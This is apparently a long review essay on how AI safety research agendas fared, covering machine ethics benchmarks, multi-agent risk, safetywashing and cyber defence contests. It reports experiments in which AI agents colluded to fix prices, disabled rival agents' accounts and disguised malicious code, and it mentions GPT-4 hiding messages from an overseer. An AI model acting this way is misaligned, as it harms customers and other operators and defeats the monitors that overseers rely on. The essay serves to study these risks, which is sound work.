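In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged a problem with teaching morality as a body of knowledge. Sociopaths can be intelligent and know what is wrong, but that doesn't necessarily make them behave well. This objection applies especially to language models, which learn from a vast amount of moral argument and can predict what a decent person would say without having any tendency to act that way.

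*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) studied how to get models to act on their moral understanding, using older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it into fictional dilemmas, although advising somebody is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results on separate audits.

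The experiments support the original hope of machine ethics, since practice in moral reasoning carried over into behaviour. They also show that a benchmark is poor training material, because a developer could raise the score without making the model more trustworthy elsewhere. But one company's results on fictional dilemmas cannot settle the matter. Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, has written that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

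Models' moral knowledge may also be patchier than their scores suggest. A 2026 comparison tested six leading language models on standard ethical vignettes, and they generally did better than people without expert training. On new scenarios written for the study, which scattered the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, the models did worse than those people. Items in ETHICS, like most vignettes, present the important facts and little else, but an agent sorting through a thousand emails has to notice for itself that one of them is evidence of fraud.

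### Power and moral philosophy

In 2022 only a handful of people worked on power aversion, which means training models not to gain more power than a task requires. Woodside and Hendrycks noted the obvious difficulty that a company or an army may not want a system limited in this way.

Since then, researchers have made some progress in measuring power. MACHIAVELLI adds up four kinds: physical energy, money, influence on others' wellbeing, and social influence. The artificial conscience, which penalises expected gains in power along with other harms, cut the trained agent's total from 64 to 6 per cent above a random agent's. Some of MACHIAVELLI's labels are odd, however. *Just Ask Jev* describes a scene in which an afternoon nap is labelled as power, perhaps because physical energy counts, but pretending to be a rich guest is not. InstrumentalEval, a newer test of power-seeking, has only 31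 items in that study, so changing one label noticeably changes a detector's score.

Developers now address power-seeking by AI models mainly through general alignment training. Anthropic's constitution, for example, lists not seeking power in unauthorised ways among the behaviours Anthropic wants from Claude. This helps in part, but developers also have a commercial reason to give agents more power, since an agent is more useful to customers when it can use their files, accounts and money.

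In 2022, nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika called value clarification. They wanted systems that could produce original moral arguments and find inconsistencies in existing views, so that humanity would not lock in mistaken values. The 2021 paper had suggested starting with philosophy olympiad questions, or with predicting how influential a philosophy paper would be.

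No well-known benchmark or institution is devoted to the item. Researchers who expect philosophical skill to come with general intelligence have a reason to wait. Success is also hard to define, because philosophers do not agree on what counts as progress in ethics, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof. Woodside and Hendrycks also noted the worry that nobody would trust such progress if it came from a machine.

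## Why did multi-agent existential safety stay small?

Multi-agent existential safety is research on preventing catastrophes that arise when many AI systems and many stakeholders interact. These catastrophes can happen even if every system obeys its owner, because the owners may have different aims. Seventeen of the 29 directions that Critch and Krueger proposed in 2020 involve more than one person or more than one system. Yet multi-agent safety of any kind accounts for only 45 papers in the conference classification.

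### When one system serves one person

Critch and Krueger group problems by how many humans and AI systems are involved, which matters because the problems change as either number grows. One person with many systems has to keep them from interfering with each other. When several people share a powerful system, the committee that oversees it may need to keep discussions about shutting it down secret from the system.

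When many people and many systems are involved, there may be nobody in charge of the result. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and the system learns to use it and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop.

Things can also go badly when every system works as intended. Suppose companies A and B each let an AI decide on its behalf whether to race ahead with a risky technology or hold back. The table shows each company's payoff, with A's first.

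| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's delegate restrains, A's delegate gets its owner 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B's delegate races, A's delegate gets its owner 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. Racing is better by one point either way, and the same is true for B's delegate. Both delegates therefore race, and each owner ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making either delegate more faithful to its owner would not help, because both are already perfectly faithful.

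Either a binding contract between the owners or a government that punished racing would solve the problem. To show why such remedies might come too late, Critch and Krueger imagined that within ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. Critch and Krueger thought powerful AI delegates could conceivably be as disruptive, but did not predict that they would be.

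### Two proposals for a world of many systems

One many-to-many research direction, "capacity oversight criteria", would help outsiders decide which AI developers to inspect. Researchers would work out what resources a group needs to build a prepotent system, one that could transform the Earth and that nobody could then stop. Groups with those resources would have to register and admit auditors, much as some American farm regulations apply only to farms above a certain size or with more than a certain amount of stored fuel.

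Nobody can safely find the threshold by building such systems. Critch and Krueger suggested measuring how much speed and memory help a system win games against people or other programs, and eventually developing a theory that predicts, without a contest, which of two systems would dominate. They saw a risk that the experiments would themselves favour domineering systems, and they expected developers to stay just below any published limit. Regulators have since adopted a cruder version of the idea, based on computing power rather than a theory of dominance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

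"Human-compatible equilibria", the last of the 29 directions, concerns whether people can keep a role in an economy full of AI systems. Critch and Krueger described a business owner, Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients. To keep up with competitors in Google's rankings, she lets a search-optimisation firm choose the layout, then choose the headlines, and finally write the posts. She is not in equilibrium as the blog's writer, because she has an incentive to replace herself.

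They built on the idea of a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program and neither would want to replace it after seeing the other's. In the example with the two companies, suppose both owners publish their delegates' code, and each delegate restrains if the other's code is identical to its own and races otherwise. Both delegates restrain, so each owner gets 3. An owner who substitutes any different program gets at most 1 because the other delegate will race, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

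Now suppose that one owner makes her own decisions. The other company's delegate cannot read her mind as it could read code, so it races, and she gets at most 1. She would get 3 by handing the decision to a readable delegate, so the arrangement that helped the two machines gives her a reason to stop deciding for herself.

A human-compatible equilibrium would remove that reason. Critch and Krueger defined it as a triple (H, P, Q) of a person, a program that models the person's decisions, and an AI system. P and Q must be in program equilibrium, and P must predict very accurately how H would act towards Q. The programs need not be copies of each other. Critch had shown in 2019 that programs can also cooperate by proving facts about each other's future choices, and the next step was to try something similar with models of human decision-making. The danger is that the same mathematics could help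 AI systems form stable arrangements with one another that leave people out.

Practical progress has been slow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still described many results on transparency and commitment between agents as very much theoretical.

### Cooperation as a research field

Six months after Critch and Krueger's overview, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made a broader proposal in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They wanted AI researchers to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they used traffic to illustrate four things this requires. A self-driving car needs to understand others, for example whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It also needs to communicate, perhaps to warn the cars behind it about debris. Commitment matters when a driver waiting for a parking space would let other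 drivers pass if those drivers could promise not to take it. Institutions such as congestion charges can make all drivers better off.

Dafoe and colleagues also discussed pandemics and arms control, but a researcher could work on any of this without thinking about extinction. They chose the name "cooperative AI" because, unlike "multi-agent AI" or "game theory", it makes the social purpose of the research clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, began in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, so a complete lack of money cannot explain why the research stayed small.

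Hammond, who works at the Foundation, and 43 co-authors sorted the dangers into three kinds of failure. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when other people need them to compete. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, trouble making credible promises, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and security weaknesses.

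To study miscoordination, the team trained two language models on the driving customs of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Since the team taught the models incompatible rules, the experiment shows how much damage such rules can do but not how often agents will have them.

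The evidence on conflict comes from GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models prevented the resource's collapse only 54 per cent of the time.

The evidence on collusion is the strongest because it comes from a real market. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, and an economic study found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed. However, these algorithms were much simpler than language models, and the harm was higher petrol prices. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that they were looking for more concrete, smaller-scale examples than Critch and Krueger's.

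Miscoordination will probably become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from agents' incentives, which more capable agents can act on more effectively.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) returned to existential risk. Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 overview, so the paper is partly a continuation by one of the item's proposers.

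They start by observing that economies and governments currently serve people reasonably well. This is partly due to deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order.

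If AI systems do most of the work, institutions will need people less. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to competitors that let AI decide. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already the case in some oil states, and automated police can't refuse its orders. All this could happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked, as in the example of the two delegates. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and perhaps to feed themselves.

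Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions would correct the others. Taxing AI companies and distributing the money, for example, would, they argue, make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They accept that people might stay rich through investments or state payments, but they still count that outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, because people would no longer decide what most of the economy is for.

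*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment might lead voters to stop the process while they still can, and companies might invest less in AI if their customers had less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that rivalry between states makes stopping expensive. Neither side has evidence that settles the matter. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism without estimating how likely it is, but they suggest measurements that would help, such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

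Research on multi-agent existential safety has thus split into experiments that mostly concern modest harms and work on existential risk that consists mostly of argument.

### Four explanations

Many researchers had no suitable agents to study, though this shortage explains the field's small size much better in the early years than in the most recent ones. Hammond and colleagues say that systems of interacting advanced agents were rare, and that those in use, for example in automated warehouses, were often tightly controlled. Computer scientists have simulated groups of agents since the 1970s, so the shortage cannot be the whole explanation. But those agents were simple, and findings about them did not necessarily apply to advanced ones. As of early 2025, methods by which simple learning agents reward one another for cooperating had not really transferred to language models.

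The lack of an agreed benchmark has been a more persistent obstacle. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats multi-agent risks as a separate category because tests of single agents cannot predict them. But tests of several agents are hard to score. In a game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. When goals partly overlap, an agent's result depends much more on its partner. For example, a delegate that restrains itself gets 3 with one partner and 0 with another, so a single score would be misleading. Researchers have built individual tests such as GovSim, but Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) still lists realistic, reproducible testbeds among its priorities for new funding.

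A third explanation is that no single developer is responsible for the problem. A company can test its own model before release, but it cannot easily test how that model will behave among competitors' agents, and it has no authority over those agents. It may also lose business if its agents hold back and its competitors' agents do not. Safeguards against jailbreaks, by contrast, allow a company to sell its own product. This explanation fits the pattern of research best, because developers study the teams of agents they run themselves, while research on agents with different owners relies heavily on charities and public funders.

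Finally, an agent that is good at cooperating may also be good at colluding. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that cooperative skill could help a group exclude or coerce others. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, describes separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides an example. Between three and eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used the public listings to match prices to the penny. In the earlier table, the sellers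 had moved from 1, 1 to 3, 3, but at the expense of customers, whom the table leaves out. Yet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would have been welcome, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

The worry about collusion, though reasonable, probably did little to slow research. Work on jailbreaks and tests for dangerous capabilities can also help attackers, yet both areas grew. Developers also have their own reason to study collusion, because they use some models to monitor others. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

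### Large teams and different owners

Developers now run very large teams of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 of Anthropic's agents reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, sharing their work through a database and a code repository. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

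These precautions help against a team that tries to do something its owner would not allow. But the agents had the same goal and the same owner, so this is a case of one human with many systems. The main difficulty in such a team is coordination, and Anthropic's agents failed in an earlier attempt at the proof because they lost track of the project. The agents also could not leave their sealed environment to meet a competitor's agents, so the experiment excluded the many-to-many problem by design.

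Another of Anthropic's 2026 experiments came closer to it. Three copies of a model had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

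Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. That is a large improvement, although the Mythos agents often locked the others out first. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. This works inside one company, where somebody has authority over all three agents, but there may be no such person when the agents belong to rival companies or countries.

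All three agents were also copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and developers, but still to behave more alike than people do. This similarity creates its own danger. When Anthropic had agents share a computing system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million jobs.

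The best sign of change came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA (a British public research funder) announced a funding call with support from Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* acknowledges that most of today's teams of agents have a single owner and asks for research on agents that different actors deploy. It names Critch and Krueger's overview among the earlier work behind the call. Individual grants can reach $1 million, so the fund could pay for ten projects at that maximum or 33 at $300,000. Applications closed only in August, too recently for the grants to have produced much research.

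The call covers testbeds, the behaviour of agent networks, oversight, and systems for identity, reputation and commitment. The work on commitment could help with the two delegates' dilemma, because it might let their owners make promises that each side can verify. None of the four priority areas is about keeping people from being replaced, which human-compatible equilibria were meant to do.

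## Did safety researchers account for the capabilities their work added?

Much safety research has unwanted side effects. Research that makes AI agents better at cooperating, for example, can also help them collude. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika were most concerned about capabilities externalities, where safety work also improves general abilities such as accuracy or reasoning on ordinary tasks. They asked researchers to measure these effects. Some later work from their own circle did so, and an American funder adopted a weaker version of the idea, but there is little sign that the practice became standard.

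### Progress beyond the trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not consider capability bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues a bad aim. They compared this to the difference between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable, quick-witted person is not necessarily honest or kind. So a researcher who raises a safety score and a capability score together has not clearly reduced the risk.

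Safety and capability often improve together. Training on a large amount of general data makes a model more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Safety research can also add capability. Work on truthfulness can do this, for example, because truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and improving accuracy is ordinary capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

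They asked researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety goal, and then how much it changes general capability, using something like accuracy on ImageNet or the score in Atari video games. Suppose safety scores normally rise by two points for each point of capability. Then

gain beyond the trend = safety gain − 2 × capability gain

| Change to the model | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain the trend predicts | Gain beyond the trend |
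|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| New training method | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Separate safeguard | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The extra data raised safety by six points, which was no more than expected from the trend. The new training method raised safety by more than the trend while also making the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count that as a better balance between safety and capabilities, but they suggested that cautious researchers prefer work like the safeguard, which adds no capability. These results depend on the slope of the trend, which researchers must estimate from existing models. If the true slope were 1.5, the extra data would have exceeded the trend by 1.5 points.

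Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection against accuracy for a set of image models to show that detection could improve by more than the gains in accuracy would predict. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without much change in accuracy.

Woodside and Hendrycks also considered how work on each problem on their list would affect capabilities. They expected power aversion to lower a model's capability, because it restricts what the model can do. The effect of honesty work was less clear, because a lie detector might uncover hidden knowledge in a model that developers could use to draw out more advanced abilities. They wanted automated moral philosophy to rely on reasoning abilities that models already had, since building a general research system would add a great deal of capability.

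### A form with fifteen questions

Critch and Krueger's 2020 warnings about side effects covered whole research directions, but Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted an analysis of each paper. They designed the X-Risk Sheet, a form that researchers can add to a paper as an appendix. It has 15 questions, eight with a tick box and seven with space for a written answer. Eight of the 15 questions concern the long term, including the hazards that the work would reduce, the catastrophe it might prevent, how fragile the findings are, and whether the method reduces capability so much that competition would stop people from using it.

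Six more questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain why their work helps safety more than capability, then describe a way it could hasten dangerous AI. They also tick up to four boxes, for work that makes progress on tasks capability researchers already study, helps with general goals such as planning or efficiency, involves skills that go with general cognitive ability in people, or makes a model safer by making it more capable. Researchers can add clarifications under the final question.

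Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples. In the sheet for their own *Jiminy Cricket* text games, they disclosed that they had modified a software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster, which contributes to general capabilities. They considered the contribution minor because similar tools existed, and left the relevant boxes empty. In the sheet for a method of detecting backdoors, they noted that reliable detectors could lead armies to trust AI more and so use it in more weapons.

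Such admissions are useful because many readers would not have thought of them. But researchers who fill in a sheet are assessing their own work, and in all five examples they judged it favourably. Hendrycks, Mazeika and their colleagues wrote two of the five papers. A researcher can also answer every question about the balance with an argument or a tick, without making either measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in their main text.

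### Signs of use

Counting the papers with an X-Risk Sheet would require searching their appendices, because researchers have no reason to mention the sheet in a title or abstract. The indirect evidence suggests limited use. Two years after the sheets were proposed, Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, wrote in *Safetywashing* (2024) that researchers had rarely tested their intuitive arguments for separating safety from capability. They still had to recommend that new safety benchmarks report how closely they track capability. The 2025 MASK honesty benchmark, which Ren, Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on, followed that advice by comparing honesty across models of different sizes.

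The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took up part of the idea in 2023. Its call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. The projects NSF then funded included one at Harvard on theoretical assurances for generative AI. Unlike a voluntary form, the call made funding depend on meeting a condition. But the condition was weaker than the original proposal, because it did not clearly exclude a project that improved safety directly and also added a lot of capability.

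Many safety researchers report effects on capability, but they mostly report losses, as the WMDP team did for its unlearning method. Such figures help persuade a developer that the loss from a safeguard is acceptable. Researchers have much less reason to present a capability gain as a drawback, since many customers and reviewers would see it as a bonus.

### Benchmarks that reward a larger model

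Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. A company can do this without saying anything false if its score on its chosen safety benchmark rises whenever it trains a larger model. The researchers tried to identify the benchmarks where this happens.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of zero and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

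Cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

where each *B* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, with half a billion weights, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, the correlation is

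ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

If four models rank first, second, third and fourth on capability, and the middle two swap places on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2. The correlation is then ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent.

In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

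| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
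| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. Training compute predicted models' ranking on ETHICS almost as well as the capability score did, with a correlation of 81.6 per cent. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model. More capable models knew more about morality, but they were also more sycophantic and did somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, where scores differed little between models. This fits the old objection that knowing what is moral does not guarantee acting morally.

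The figures varied even within ETHICS, from 75.0 per cent for judgements of wellbeing to 38.8 per cent for duties. Ren and colleagues warned against assuming that tests of knowledge always track capability and tests of behaviour never do. The ETHICS result counted against some of Hendrycks's earlier work, but two of his other benchmarks, MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, did well in the study.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. Suppose one model is 90 per cent confident in its answers and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy. In its simplest form, it gives the first model 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation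 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

Half of the 26 chat models came from two families, Llama and Qwen, so they are not independent examples. Even with 26 independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 39 per cent in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The −28.4 per cent correlation for automated jailbreaks is therefore compatible with no relationship. The results may also differ for newer models that reason at length before answering, and Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. They did not test interpretability, anomaly detection or backdoors because they thought these areas lacked well-established benchmarks.

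A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful. A researcher can apply a safety method to one model and see whether its score rises, which rules out the effect of a larger model. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers stop making such controlled comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on corrupted images, for example, used measures that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Google DeepMind had also reported a question-answering test as a measure of safety, although the test's creators had meant it only as a comparison for their bias test.

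Ren and colleagues also concluded that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on something else. That advice is reasonable if the improvement comes soon enough. But a correlation between rankings shows only that more capable models do better than less capable ones, and the more capable models could still make too many mistakes for the jobs people give them.

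### Reasons to accept side effects

Some safety problems appear only in capable models. For example, researchers can't study how a model hides a long plan until models can make long plans. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety researchers can still leave capability research to the rest of the field, work on neglected problems until more capable models arrive, and then use those models.

This answer suits a university group better than a company whose safety team depends on having its own frontier model. Some people at such companies argue that the company has to keep up with its competitors to do safety research at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any team could count on a lasting lead. Even if one could, they thought that spending more on safety might reduce the risk further.

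Another argument is that developers adopt methods that make their products better. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* points to past and current work that advanced both capabilities and alignment, and encourages capability researchers to choose such projects. Preference training is the disputed case because it made models easier to direct and also helped make ChatGPT a success.

The same difficulty appears in the X-Risk Sheet, where a large loss of capability counts against a method because competition will discourage its use, and a gain counts against it as an externality. Only methods with little effect on capability avoid both objections. That is hard but not impossible, since Anthropic's latest safeguard classifiers come close. They refuse very few ordinary requests and do not make the model more intelligent.

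Critics of the proposal also argued that the harm is small, using rough guesses. Suppose safety researchers are 10 per cent of all AI researchers, and those who ignore side effects advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. A month of their work then brings capabilities forward by

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months

Even if a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety progress does good, the harm cancels only a tenth of the benefit. Avoiding side effects would then be worthwhile only if it slowed safety research by less than 10 per cent, or by less than 1 per cent if safety researchers are 1 per cent of the total. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences in 2026 was 8.3 per cent, which is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

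This estimate's weakness is that it uses an average. Supporters of the proposal believed that research on preference training had made ChatGPT arrive considerably sooner, and a single project of that kind could speed up AI more than hundreds of others. If so, a quick check for unusually large side effects would be worth the time, even if it weren't worth asking every researcher to avoid small ones.

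### The trouble with a single measure

Accounting for added capabilities requires a measure of capability, and in late 2026 two leading developers disagreed about which one to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

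Kaplan supported this with figures for OpenAI's models, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Pretraining loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and lower is better. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
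| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Likewise, if safety researchers used loss to check whether a new form of reinforcement learning added capabilities, they would find nothing, even if it had improved the model as much as o3 improved on GPT-4o.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of the problem for reasoning models that anyone can download. Capability rose about half as fast (range 35 to 75 per cent) among models with the same perplexity as among the best open models. Ivanov cautioned that this might not apply to the leading companies' private models.

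According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A researcher who wanted to report no side effects could do so even more easily by choosing a capability benchmark that the new method was unlikely to affect.

Kaplan's answer was to use more measures. Faisal lists a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures. Few safety researchers could do all this for a single paper. The effect of one technique may be too small to detect, and no benchmark can measure the effect of an insight that someone else uses to build a better model two years later. But researchers who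 already run capability benchmarks to show that their method does little damage to capabilities could report any gains from the same results with almost no extra work.

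## What became of the requests to use machine learning for cyber defence and forecasting?

Most safety researchers who add capabilities do so as a side effect, but two agenda items involved building them on purpose: machine learning for cyber defence, and forecasting to help political leaders make better decisions. AI-assisted software repair has since grown enormously, as have AI-assisted attacks. Models have also become good forecasters, but there is little public evidence that governments rely on them.

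### Why bugs and bad decisions counted as AI safety

Somebody who breaks into the ordinary software that an AI system runs on can take control of the system, even if it is well-behaved. Some models may be too dangerous to release, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted those kept on computers that thieves could not get into. Woodside and Hendrycks added that cyberattacks on power grids could help start a war between great powers, which would then have more reason to develop AI weapons.

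Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated the argument about decisions with nuclear weapons, which were dependable, although misunderstandings and political turmoil during the Cold War led to several close calls. They wanted systems that estimate the probability of events over the coming months or years, and advisory systems that point out considerations a leader has missed and supply similar past cases. Hendrycks and Mazeika counted leaders' awareness, prudence and wisdom among the factors that determine whether a complex system fails.

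Both requests came with conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for "clearly defensive" cyber techniques because they feared that cheap automated attacks would give attackers an advantage. Woodside and Hendrycks preferred detectors to automated pentesters, which are programs that attack a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. They recorded the view that the area would do good only if funders strongly discouraged work on attack capabilities. They also said that people should discourage forecasting work if it seemed to be improving general capabilities such as reasoning or research.

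### A contest in finding and fixing flaws

The best early test of AI for cyber defence was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed its design. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, when their systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

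The scored part of the final used 48 tasks from 24 software projects, with 63 known flaws in total. The organisers had written most of these flaws, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answers from its training data. Some tasks required a system to search a whole project, and others only a recent change to it.

Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzers often get stuck because random inputs lack the format a program expects, so six teams had language models write small scripts that produced better inputs. Several teams also had models read the code, pick out suspicious passages and try to write an input that would trigger each suspected flaw.

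The scoring favoured repair:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A grouping of all the findings about one flaw | Up to 7 if correct, down to −7 if wrong |

Submissions lost up to half their value as time ran out. Incorrect submissions also reduced a team's total for the task, by 6 per cent if half its submissions were correct and by 13 per cent if only 40 per cent were. These figures fit a reduction of (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share that is correct. Under such a rule, a few mistakes barely lower a team's score, but flooding developers with bad reports lowers it sharply.

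The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

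The results combine the work of seven teams, so no single system did this well. But they showed that language models could help repair software flaws as well as find them, which Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested in 2021. DARPA had its own reasons for holding the contest. It had run a similar one, focused on exploiting programs, from 2014 to 2016, before any of the overview papers.

### A thousand flaws in one run

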